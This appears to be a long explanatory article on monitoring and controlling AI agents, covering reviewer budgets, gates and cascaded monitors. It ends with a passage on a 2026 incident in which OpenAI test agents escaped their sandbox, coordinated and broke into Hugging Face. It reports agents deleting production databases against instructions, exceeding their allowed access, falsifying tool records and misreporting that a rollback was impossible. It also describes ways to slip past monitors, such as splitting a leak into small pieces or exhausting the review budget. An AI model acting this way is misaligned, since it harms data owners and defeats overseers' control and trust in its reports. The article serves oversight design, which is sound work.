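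An early monitor would have had almost nothing to watch. Replit did not yet automatically separate development databases from live ones, so the agent apparently needed no new credential or permission. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent mentioned empty query results just before the deletion. Empty results are routine in database work, and a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

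A reviewer who checked the deletion command before it ran would have had plenty of evidence against it. The command destroyed live data, and the instructions forbade changes without human approval. Those instructions came early, but they became evidence against the agent only when it tried to delete something.

Replit responded mainly by separating the databases and improving recovery, so that a mistaken deletion would be harder to make and easier to reverse. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had wrongly reported that a rollback wouldn't work.

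In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the database and backups of the start-up PocketOS in nine seconds. The hosting company's software let one call delete both without confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The deletion did have a precursor, since the agent was trying to get past a credentials mismatch during a routine task, according to Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*. But agents often run into login problems, and a nine-second deletion leaves nobody time to respond.

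Zenity Labs also mentions an agent that deleted a security researcher's emails despite her instruction to confirm first. Such an instruction relies on the agent to stop itself, which isn't necessary when a reviewer holds the deletion.

### Harm spread over many small actions

A boundary check is weakest when no single action looks harmful. Suppose the sales company blocks any message with more than 50 customer records, and a misdirected agent sends 40 records in each of 250 replies. The agent leaks 10,000 records without triggering the block.

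A monitor that keeps a running total would catch this at the second reply, but only if the replies belong to the same run. If the agent handles each customer in a separate run, the total restarts at zero each time. The monitors in *Blocking at the Boundary* have access to only one run at a time, plus any memory the agent loads at the start. To catch a slow leak, the company would have to keep totals across runs.

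Auto mode handles some simpler forms of splitting. According to Anthropic, auto mode's reviewer treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the reviewer judges what the program does.

Harm can also build up where no reviewer looks. In OpenAI's example, 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act there unseen, or make a harmless-looking request to leave. Auto mode likewise doesn't check edits inside the project folder, on the grounds that people can review them later. If an agent slips a flaw into the code, someone then has to catch it before the company releases the software.

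### Delay and interruptions to honest work

Automated checks are fairly quick. *StepGuard* takes about 0.6 seconds per tool call, which adds 2.5 seconds to an average AgentDojo task, or about 7% of the total time. The *PROACT-Agent* guard typically takes half a second, but it takes more than a second once the record exceeds 6,000 tokens, and many agents produce much longer records. PAA can require several model calls for one action, so it is presumably slower than either.

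Mistaken blocks are more disruptive. With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA interrupts 5% to 7% of the honest runs that take an external or lasting action before the final result. It also withholds the finished result in 8% to 14% of all honest runs. With GPT-5.5, the interruption rate rises to 11% to 16% and the withholding rate to 21% to 38%. Auto mode wrongly blocks only 0.4% of tool calls, but if its errors are independent, an honest session with 50 tool calls has an 18% chance of at least one false block.

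How much a false block disrupts the agent's work depends on what happens after it. Claude Code and Codex both tell the agent why the action was denied and let it look for a safer way, so a false block often means only one more attempt. Because this also gives a misdirected agent more attempts, both products limit repeated denials. OpenAI also recommends widening the sandbox slightly to cover common safe work, instead of sending routine requests to the reviewer.

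### Gaps in the early record

Checking an action just before it takes effect works only if the record the checker reads still includes the early steps. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, the guard model AgentDoG could not fit the whole record into its input for 17% of the Claude Code decisions and 42% of the Codex ones. Its verdicts were close to chance for both agents, though the missing text may not be the only reason.

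PAA had the full record but sometimes failed to link related parts of it. Its recall was lowest on code review tasks, at 33% to 78% depending on the agent and model. Incomplete tracing caused about a third of the misses on those tasks. Typically, the agent had already written a corrupted report, and PAA didn't link the agent's final message to that report.

PAA can also miss false information that looks like ordinary data if nothing else in the record contradicts it. When Liu and colleagues removed the check for contradictions, recall fell by 8 to 27 percentage points. If the refund agent had never opened the genuine payment records, PAA would have had less evidence against the note.

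A reviewer that sees a fuller record may be deceived by what it reads. Anthropic removes tool results from auto mode's view to keep planted text away from the reviewer, and removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic put them back, the reviewer did worse on cases of overstepping. The reviewer often doesn't need them, since an action such as sending passwords to an unknown website is wrong whatever prompted it. But such a reviewer would probably approve the $3,612.59 refund, because a refund was part of the job and the deception was in a tool result. Auto-review does read tool results, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it.

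Giving the reviewer facts from a source the agent can't rewrite may avoid this trade-off. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic's main change was to give the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

An overseer who judges an action just before it takes effect should still log what the agent reads, the source of that material and any restrictions the user has set. Logging a step takes far less review effort than judging it.

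## Dividing a fixed number of reviews between steps

Even with a complete log, the overseer has to choose which steps to review carefully. A company whose agents finish 10,000 runs a day may have staff to read only a few hundred actions closely. The general rule is to assign the next review to the step where it prevents the most expected harm per hour of reviewer time, and to recalculate as reviews cover more of each step.

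### The value of the next review

Suppose a reviewer picks a run at random from those that reach a certain step. The value of that review per unit of cost is:

```
q × r × t × L
-------------
      c
```

- **q** is the chance that the run is harmful and nobody has stopped it yet. It equals the number of harmful runs still going at that step, divided by the number of all runs that reach it.
- **r** is recall, the chance that the reviewer recognises a harmful run at that step.
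- **t** is the chance that the response comes in time. It is 1 if the agent has to wait for the verdict.
- **L** is the harm that the run would do, in money or any other unit that the overseer uses for every step.
- **c** is the cost of the review, in minutes, tokens or money.

Reviews at one step lower q at the others, because a run that has already been stopped doesn't need to be stopped again, so the overseer has to recalculate q.

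False alarms reduce the value of a review. If f is the false alarm rate and W is the loss from wrongly stopping a harmless run, the overseer should subtract (1 − q) × f × W from the top of the fraction, which can make the result negative. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of when an environmental AI system should hand cases to a person, found that review slightly raised total losses when a miss counted as 5 units of loss, but cut them by 78.4% when a miss counted as 100. The reviewer's accuracy also mattered. In a simulation, the system was right 92.7% of the time without review, but only 91.3% when it handed cases to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time.

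### An example with 300 reviews

In this invented example, 5 of a company's 10,000 daily agent runs are harmful. Each harmful run reads outside text, then uses a new credential, then sends something to a new address. A reviewer can block any of these steps. Every harmful run does the same damage and every review takes equally long, so only q and r differ between steps.

| Step | Harmless runs that reach it | Recall | Harmful runs stopped per 100 reviews | Harmful runs stopped with up to 300 reviews |
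|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads outside text | 5,997 (60%) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Uses a new credential | 200 (2%) | 0.6 | 1.46 | 3.0, using only 205 |
| Sends to a new address | 500 (5%) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 2.5 |

The first reviews should go to the credential step. Only 205 runs reach it, so 205 reviews cover it completely and stop 3 of the 5 harmful runs. Reviewers recognise harm more reliably at the sending step, but more harmless runs reach it, so 300 reviews there stop only 2.5 harmful runs. Reviewing what agents read does very little here, since it takes about 6,000 reviews to stop one harmful run.

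Covering the credential step leaves 95 reviews and 2 harmful runs. Those 2 are now among about 502 runs that send to a new address, so a review there is less than half as likely to stop a harmful run as it was before. The 95 reviews stop another 0.3 harmful runs on average, for a total of about 3.3.

This order depends on r, the recall at the credential step. The first review there stops 5r/205 harmful runs on average, and the first review at the sending step stops 5 × 0.85/505. The two are equal when r is about 0.345, so the sending step comes first if r is lower than that.

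Close to that point, the rule can mislead because it is based only on the value of the next review. If recall at the credential step is 0.38, the first review is worth more there than at the sending step. But covering the credential step and using the other 95 reviews at the sending step stops about 2.4 harmful runs, while using all 300 at the sending step stops 2.5. The mixed plan does worse because its last 95 reviews partly repeat earlier checks of the same runs. It stops more harmful runs only when recall at the credential step exceeds about 0.41. An overseer should therefore compare the totals for a few complete plans as well as the value of the next review.

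False alarms widen the gap between steps. If reviewers wrongly stop 5% of the harmless runs they check, covering the credential step stops about 10 harmless runs along with the 3 harmful ones. Spending 300 reviews on the reading step stops 15 harmless runs and 0.05 harmful ones, or 300 harmless runs for every harmful one.

The overseer also can't wait until evening to rank the whole day's runs, because agents need their verdicts at once. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which an agent can make only a few lookups and must choose which outside resources to check. Its algorithm drops every candidate whose predicted value falls below a threshold, then ranks the rest by value per unit of cost and selects from the top until it reaches the limit for that step or for the whole task. The threshold keeps mediocre early candidates from using up the lookups.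 In the example, the equivalent is to review every use of a new credential and a random 19% of the messages to new addresses.

### What changes a review's cost and recall

Overseers can often catch more violations without adding reviews by changing what the reviewer sees. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on 4,897 tool calls by agents doing penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission). Professional testers had marked 7.7% of the calls as going beyond what the client allowed. A reviewer that saw only a general policy and the proposed call caught almost none of these violations, because the limits were in the user's request. Including the request adds only a few tokens to the review.

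Price was a poor guide to quality in the same test. The best reviewer was GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights. It had an F1 score of 0.66 and cost about a third as much per call as the best proprietary model, which scored 0.60. Agreement between the human experts corresponded to an F1 of 0.78.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it is asked to judge. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. On prompt injections, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, barely better than chance.

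The computation needed for each review depends heavily on how much of the record it covers. Some of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested reread the whole conversation at every message. Over 50 messages of equal length, they would read 1,275 messages' worth of text instead of 50. Storing the results of earlier processing avoids much of this work. In Claude Code's auto mode, the slow check receives the same input as the quick one except for the final instruction, so Anthropic can reuse nearly all of the quick check's processing of that input.

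A human reviewer's recall also depends on how many reviews they have already done. The testers' refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment fell by about 70% over a long session, while Anthropic found that auto mode's rate stayed flat. If recall at the credential step fell by the same proportion, from 0.6 to about 0.18, sending would become the better step to review first. The company could avoid this by sharing the reviews among more people.

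### Using an early step to choose late reviews

The overseer can also use one step to decide which runs to check at another. If new credentials and new addresses are unrelated in harmless runs, only about 10 harmless runs a day involve both, while all 5 harmful runs do. Reviewing just the 15 messages from those runs stops 4.25 harmful runs, more than any of the 300-review plans above.

Even if every harmless run with a new credential also wrote to a new address, 205 reviews of these messages would stop 4.25, while 205 reviews at the credential step would stop 3.0.

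Adding the 205 credential reviews raises the total to 4.7, because the reviewer gets a second chance to catch runs missed the first time. This plan uses about 217 reviews and leaves 83. But it would miss an agent that takes the records from an unsecured backup, because that agent never uses a new credential.

### A gate tuned on its own mistakes

A gate can apply many such conditions automatically. Zhang, Yang and Xu built one with two kinds of rules (*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, 2026). Single-event rules depend only on the pending action and match, for example, a shell command that contains certain words. Sequence rules also depend on earlier events and match, for example, an agent sending something out after reading sensitive data. If any rule matches, a language model audits the action before it takes effect.

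The researchers didn't write the rules by hand. They started with a single rule, which sent every action that could change something or send information out to the auditor. Another model then studied the missed harmful runs and the false alarms, and proposed new gate rules and new instructions for the auditor. The researchers kept a revision only if it improved this score:

```
J = recall − false alarm rate − 0.1 × (tokens used ÷ tokens used at the start)
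```

Under this formula, halving the number of tokens counts as much as gaining 5 percentage points of recall. A percentage point of false alarms counts the same as a percentage point of recall, which suits a benchmark where about half of the runs are harmful. In the 10,000-run example, one point of false alarms means about 100 harmless runs flagged a day, while one point of recall means 0.05 harmful runs caught, so a company would need to give false alarms much more weight.

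After five rounds of tuning, the researchers tested the gate on 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them harmful. None of the tasks had appeared during tuning.

| What the auditor checked | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
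| Actions chosen by the tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 347 audits to flag 59 harmful runs, or about 6 audits for each. Auditing everything took 1,215 audits and flagged 66. The extra 868 audits flagged a net 7 more harmful runs, at about 124 audits each, and raised 4 more false alarms. A company that could use those extra audits elsewhere would probably do better to accept the gate's misses.

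The untuned gate caught less than half as many harmful runs as full review. It still sent most actions to the auditor, so the skipped actions alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Tuning changed both the rules and the auditor's instructions, and the test doesn't show how much each change helped.

Full review caught ten harmful runs that the tuned system missed, while the tuned system caught three that full review missed. Zhang and colleagues traced the ten to two causes:

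- In five runs, the gate skipped the action that gave the agent away. A software upgrade and a call from a Python program used words that weren't on its list, and no rule covered a final report. The other two were browser clicks, which the benchmark records by number, so the gate couldn't tell what the agent had clicked.
- In the other five, the auditor did check the relevant actions but judged them too mildly. A run counts as flagged after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones, and these runs didn't reach either threshold.

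Better rules could fix some of the first group, though the clicks would need a better log. The second group needs a better auditor or a different threshold.

The false alarm rate varied widely between sets of runs. It was 5.9% on the test set, though that is only 4 of 68 runs. On a separate validation set, tuning raised recall from 31.7% to 78.0% but doubled the false alarm rate from 12.1% to 24.2%, or from 4 to 8 of the 33 harmless runs. Five of those 8 came from the rule that adds up "suspicious" verdicts, because a few harmless runs drew such verdicts repeatedly. Most of the validation tasks had also appeared in training, so the validation set should have been easier than the test set. A company that adopts such a gate would probably see a false alarm rate different from both figures.

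The recall figures also depend on the researchers' unusual choice to count safeguard refusals as alarms. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic's safeguards sometimes refused to process a record because of the harmful material in it. Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 rest on refusals alone. If refusals were not counted, the tuned system's recall could be as low as 55.6%, and full review's could fall to 64.2%.

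In two simulated attacks on groups of agents, the gated system caught all 20 attack runs and used 82% and 86% fewer tokens than full review. Most of the saving came from harmless runs, in which the gate triggered only one audit in total. The harmless runs included no legitimate sensitive operations, so a real company would probably save less.

### Attacks that the gate has never seen

Reviewers never see what a gate lets through, so its blind spots can persist unnoticed. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, measured such blind spots for web traffic, where a fast model closes most requests and escalates the rest to a slower reviewer. They trained detectors on several types of attack, leaving one out, and let each detector escalate at most 5% of harmless requests.

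Path traversal attacks try to reach files outside the folder a website is meant to share. One detector, ModernBERT, caught nearly all of them when its training included that type of attack, but escalated only 50% to 81% of the same requests when it did not. Two general-purpose models, Jev and Clef, escalated at least 97.6% of every type of attack without special training, though their general training data may have included these well-known attacks.

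The Purdue gate's word lists are vulnerable to the same problem. Rules based on an action's effect, such as reviewing every message to a new recipient, probably depend less on whether anyone has seen the attack before.

Attackers can also try to exhaust the review budget. When Kisielewicz and colleagues padded harmless requests with meaningless parameters, Clef escalated 97% of them. Someone who can trigger the company's gate could use up its 300 reviews in the morning and attack in the afternoon. The overseer can limit this by capping the reviews any one source can trigger and reserving some for each part of the day.

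### Combining cheap and expensive monitors

A monitor that uses a lot of compute is worth running only where its result could change the decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) applies this to detecting when users ask Google's models for help with cyberattacks. A probe that uses almost no compute scores each prompt. If the score is very low or very high, the system uses the probe's classification. Scores in between are uncertain, so the system sends those prompts to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

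Combining the probe with Flash, and sending Flash about 8% of prompts, gave a lower error than using either alone. The combination could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the margins of error are wide. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks because attacks are rare. Their test covered single prompts and conversations, so it gives only indirect evidence about agents' actions.

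Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for conversations with Claude. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, a probe screens everything and passes what it flags to a stronger classifier, and this takes roughly 1% extra computing. Over a month, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

These designs correct different mistakes. If the expensive monitor checks only what the cheap one has flagged, as in auto mode, it can clear false alarms but can't catch attacks the cheap one missed. If it checks the cases the cheap one is unsure about, it can correct both kinds of error, except where the cheap one was confidently wrong. The first filter in a chain should therefore err towards raising an alarm.

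Combining monitors can only improve results up to a limit. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics. For each action, the monitor calculates how many times more likely the evidence would be if the action were harmful than if it were harmless. It then blocks the actions with the highest ratios, up to the number of false blocks that the company will tolerate. As long as agents don't change their behaviour in response, no combination of monitors using the same evidence can miss fewer harmful actions for that number of false blocks. A second monitor can therefore help only if it adds new evidence or the first one uses the existing evidence badly.

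*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) shows how much new evidence can matter. Twelve small models decided whether to approve payments, and each read one of three sources. Every attack that reliably got a model to approve a fraudulent payment worked through one source and affected only the models that read it. Requiring approvals based on at least two sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% and was no safer. The two-source rule still had a gap, because one planted note led so many models to reject a correct payment that all the remaining approvals came from a single source. Adding a simple program that compares payment details, and whose result persuasive text can't change, closed this gap for the attacks tested.

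The total of 4.7 in the example assumes that the two reviews of each suspicious run fail independently. If the sending reviewer misses only runs that the credential reviewer also missed, the total falls to 4.25, and the 205 credential reviews add nothing. Zanolini's results suggest giving the second reviewer a separate source to check the address against, such as the company's own list of customers and suppliers.

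### Why some reviews should be random

The marginal rule depends on estimates of q and r, and updating them from targeted reviews biases them. If reviewers look only at runs with new credentials, they will find harm only in those runs, and the overseer may conclude that there is none elsewhere.

Tax authorities have the same difficulty. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues used US tax records from 2006 to 2014 to simulate choosing, from more than 10,000 returns, 600 a year to audit.

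| How the simulation chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error in estimated underreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underreporting | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| The same, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |

When a tenth of the audits were random, the error fell by more than half and the audits found about 5% less tax, a difference within the margin of error. Henderson and colleagues also tested a method that groups returns by predicted risk, samples the risky groups more often, and weights each result by one divided by its chance of selection. This method found $41.5 million with an average error of 0.4%, though individual estimates varied much more between simulations.

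An overseer can use the same weighting. If reviewers check a random 19% of messages to new addresses, each harmful message they find counts as about five. This works only if the overseer records how likely each reviewed item was to be selected.

Random reviews are a poor way to catch rare harm directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends random or stratified selection for some of the audits that test whether staff understand research done by AI. It calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the audited work would fail. If 5 in 10,000 runs were harmful, reaching the same 99% chance of finding one would require about 9,200 random reviews, even if reviewers never missed anything. At 30 reviews a day, they would find about one harmful run every two months.

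Those thirty reviews are still useful for checking the gate. If 3,000 random reviews over 100 days find no harm, and the reviewers would have recognised any, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10 runs a day are harmful. This limit is loose, but it includes harm by routes that nobody has mapped. In the original plan, taking the thirty reviews from the sending step would let through only about 0.1 more harmful runs a day.

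Random selection also makes reviews harder to evade, because no route is certain to avoid review if every step has some chance of being checked. The marginal rule takes the attackers' routes as fixed, but an attacker who learns that only new credentials lead to a review will try to do without them. As in the inspection game, *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) has the auditor commit to the chance of each audit before the other side acts, assuming the response that is worst for the auditor.

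The plan that checks new addresses after new credentials leaves 83 reviews. The overseer could use 50 of them on messages to new addresses from the other 490 or so runs, which would give about a 9% chance of catching an attack that used the backup. The remaining 33 could go to runs drawn from the whole day's work, and reviewers should read each of these runs from beginning to end.

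## Responding to early alarms: the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

A review prevents harm only if someone acts on what it finds. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen agents doing some of the same things about six weeks earlier.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could measure the most the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but it could fetch software through a shared package server, which was inside OpenAI's network and could reach the internet.

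In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents given these tasks were the most likely to look for ways to cheat. These tasks make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

### What staff noticed before the break-in

On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents for a file it couldn't find. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. On May 26, agents used the server to reach the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed both the message board and the internet access around then.

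On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a security tool detected a scan of the internal network and raised an alarm. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. Two days later, agents were running their own programs on the server.

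Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the server and put it out of service. After another alarm on July 5, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. Early on July 6 they brought a rebuilt server online, and this change also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

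### The break-in

The repairs held for less than two days. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt server, and by that evening they had a new message board.

The fullest account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They report that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the main board's first three hours. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

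On July 9, agents broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and used it as a base. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed online and shared them on the board. At 04:38 on July 11, agents got Hugging Face's production systems to reveal internal credentials. They were running their own commands there by that afternoon, and within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access in several parts of the network.

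The agents mainly wanted to learn how to fool the program that scored their answers, because they believed it would check how they had found those answers. It didn't, so the attack didn't improve their scores. According to the Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. They also copied private source code and many internal credentials.

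Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security signals, which had connected several of them. The company could have noticed sooner. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time. The company cut the agents off on July 13, more than two days after the break-in.

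OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was happening. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alarm that finally led OpenAI to its own agents came on July 19, and it concerned an attack on OpenAI's internal systems:

| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool reports unusual account activity connected with the package server |
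| 14:43 | Agents steal more credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a host machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The agents therefore had more than five and a half hours after the alarm, during which they did some of their most serious damage to OpenAI's own systems. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

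### Why the warnings didn't stop the agents

The early warnings left enough time for even a slow human response. The sighting in May came more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, the June alarm about two weeks before, and the July 5 alarm more than five days before.

Detection did fail in places. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning but didn't run them on these evaluations, and nobody at OpenAI saw what the agents were doing between July 8 and July 13. But better detection would not have changed what happened on June 27. The alarm was correct, and responders had found out that agents were talking to each other and moving through the network, but they misjudged how much it mattered.

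OpenAI hasn't explained that decision. One critique, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, complains that the technical report includes none of the employees' reasoning. A likely explanation is that agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so a network scan could look like the test working as intended. Precursor steps are usually hard to tell apart from legitimate work, and this case was extreme because the agents' assigned work itself looked like an attack.

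The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, though the team in May and the responders in June had both seen it. The leaders therefore treated the outage as a software flaw, which they fixed. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so it now plans to name the teams that must respond and the people who can stop a run or approve its restart.

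Weekend staffing may have mattered too. June 27 was a Saturday, and July 5 and July 19 were Sundays. The break-in at Hugging Face also began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI hasn't said whether weekends slowed its response.

The importance of these warnings is easier to see now than it was then. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alarms its staff correctly dismissed, so outsiders can't tell how much the June alarm stood out. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says they should have triggered one.

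### Closing one route left the others open

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access and removed a credential that many of them shared. But the agents could still reach the package server, and the server could still reach the internet. The repairs had closed one route but left open the step that several routes had in common. OpenAI did not remove the package server from these research workloads until after July 20.

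Wiping the message board didn't remove the agents' tendency to build one. OpenAI says the research model had been in training while agents could use the first board and reach the internet. In a later review, OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing its surroundings when the expected tools didn't work. The restarted test still contained the tasks that no model had solved, so agents had the same reason to look for a way around them.

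Another warning came on July 6, before the restart, when the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. Agents probably made those attempts, which would mean they were still trying to get out. Someone checking the repair could also have taken the rejections as proof that it worked.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, but the remaining agents went on to enter its private network and download source code. Pausing only the agents a monitor has flagged would probably have a similar result, because the others could continue using whatever the flagged agents had shared.

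Agents can also use what earlier runs left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. A response to an early alarm should therefore cover every run that shares a channel with the flagged agent, and remove anything those runs have left.

### Would OpenAI's present safeguards have worked?

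OpenAI makes two claims about how its current safeguards would have performed. The first supports early oversight. OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring models' reasoning had been running, the system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A day's warning would have been plenty of time to stop the evaluation, but it might not have prevented all the harm, since agents broke into the application on Modal about two days before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't say exactly when the alert would have been sent or which action would have triggered it.

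For its review of past runs, OpenAI also improved the monitor's recall specifically for the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. It doesn't say how much of that improvement is in the system it now uses, or how often either version raises false alarms on ordinary evaluations. A monitor tuned on one incident should recognise that incident, so doing so is only weak evidence that it would catch the next one.

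These agents' intentions were also unusually easy to read from their writing. One said that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope", then went ahead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that other research has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always show its real motives. OpenAI says it designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

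The second claim supports late oversight. OpenAI ran auto-review, the action reviewer it uses in Codex, on some of the runs involved in the incident. In these preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run. OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it tested or what share of harmless actions the reviewer would have blocked.

That second figure matters a great deal for a hacking test. OpenAI also says that its production safeguards against cyberattacks would have flagged the models' ordinary work on ExploitGym as unsafe. A filter that blocked all of this work would have prevented the intrusion, but it would also have made the test impossible to run. The reviewer would have to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on someone else's computer.

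This was also a replay of recorded runs, and agents this persistent might have looked for another way after a refusal. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had falsified tool records in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the final logs its monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, which matters because a reviewer needs an accurate record of what the agent is about to do.

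Catching "most" dangerous actions is also less reassuring when many agents work together. Suppose a reviewer blocks 90% of attempts at a decisive action, and 20 agents each try it once. If the reviewer's errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one attempt gets through:

```
1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88
```

The successful agent can then share what it has gained, as one agent did with the 14 credentials. For a monitor whose alarms stop the whole group, the numbers work in the overseer's favour. If it recognises only 30% of misbehaving agents, the chance that it flags at least one of the 20 is 99.9%:

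```
1 − 0.7²⁰ = 0.999
```

Similar runs tend to fool a monitor in similar ways, so the real figures would be less extreme. The difference comes mostly from what happens after an alarm, not from how early it is raised. A late reviewer could have the same advantage if each serious block also paused the other agents instead of only refusing one action.

The claims are therefore compatible, and OpenAI could use both safeguards. But the first safeguard addresses only part of what went wrong, because OpenAI's staff received warnings earlier than the one the company now promises, and the evaluations continued.

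### The 30-minute rule

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's new response rule. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity.

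On June 27, the evaluation continued because responders saw no need to stop it. The important change under the new rule is that uncertainty leads to a pause by default. In the terms used for *StepSafe*, staff may spend half an hour asking before they have to stop.

The default will often decide the outcome, because half an hour is very little time to investigate a complicated incident. Hugging Face used AI to analyse its attack logs and still needed hours, though it estimates that the work would normally have taken days. It lost time at the start because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. A company that wants quick answers should have such a model ready before an incident.

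The rule would probably have changed what happened on June 27, since responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But it applies only to the most severe alerts, and a network scan during a hacking test might not have counted as one. OpenAI is still developing its definitions of severity, which are meant to cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Staff had seen both by the end of May. The May sighting came from a team rather than an automated monitor, so the escalation process also has to handle employees' reports, as OpenAI says it will.

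On July 19, the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. To meet it, staff would have needed to know what to pause, but they didn't connect the alarm with ExploitGym until later. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or type of test. It is also working on stopping evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

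### What agents can do in 30 minutes

Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions by the agents, according to the replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. They run from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, which is almost 108 hours, so the average is about 82 actions per half-hour. The rate varied widely, as the daily counts that noze reports show:

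| Day | Main activity | Actions | Average per half-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 (from 02:28) | Setting up a base outside OpenAI | 3,779 | 88 |
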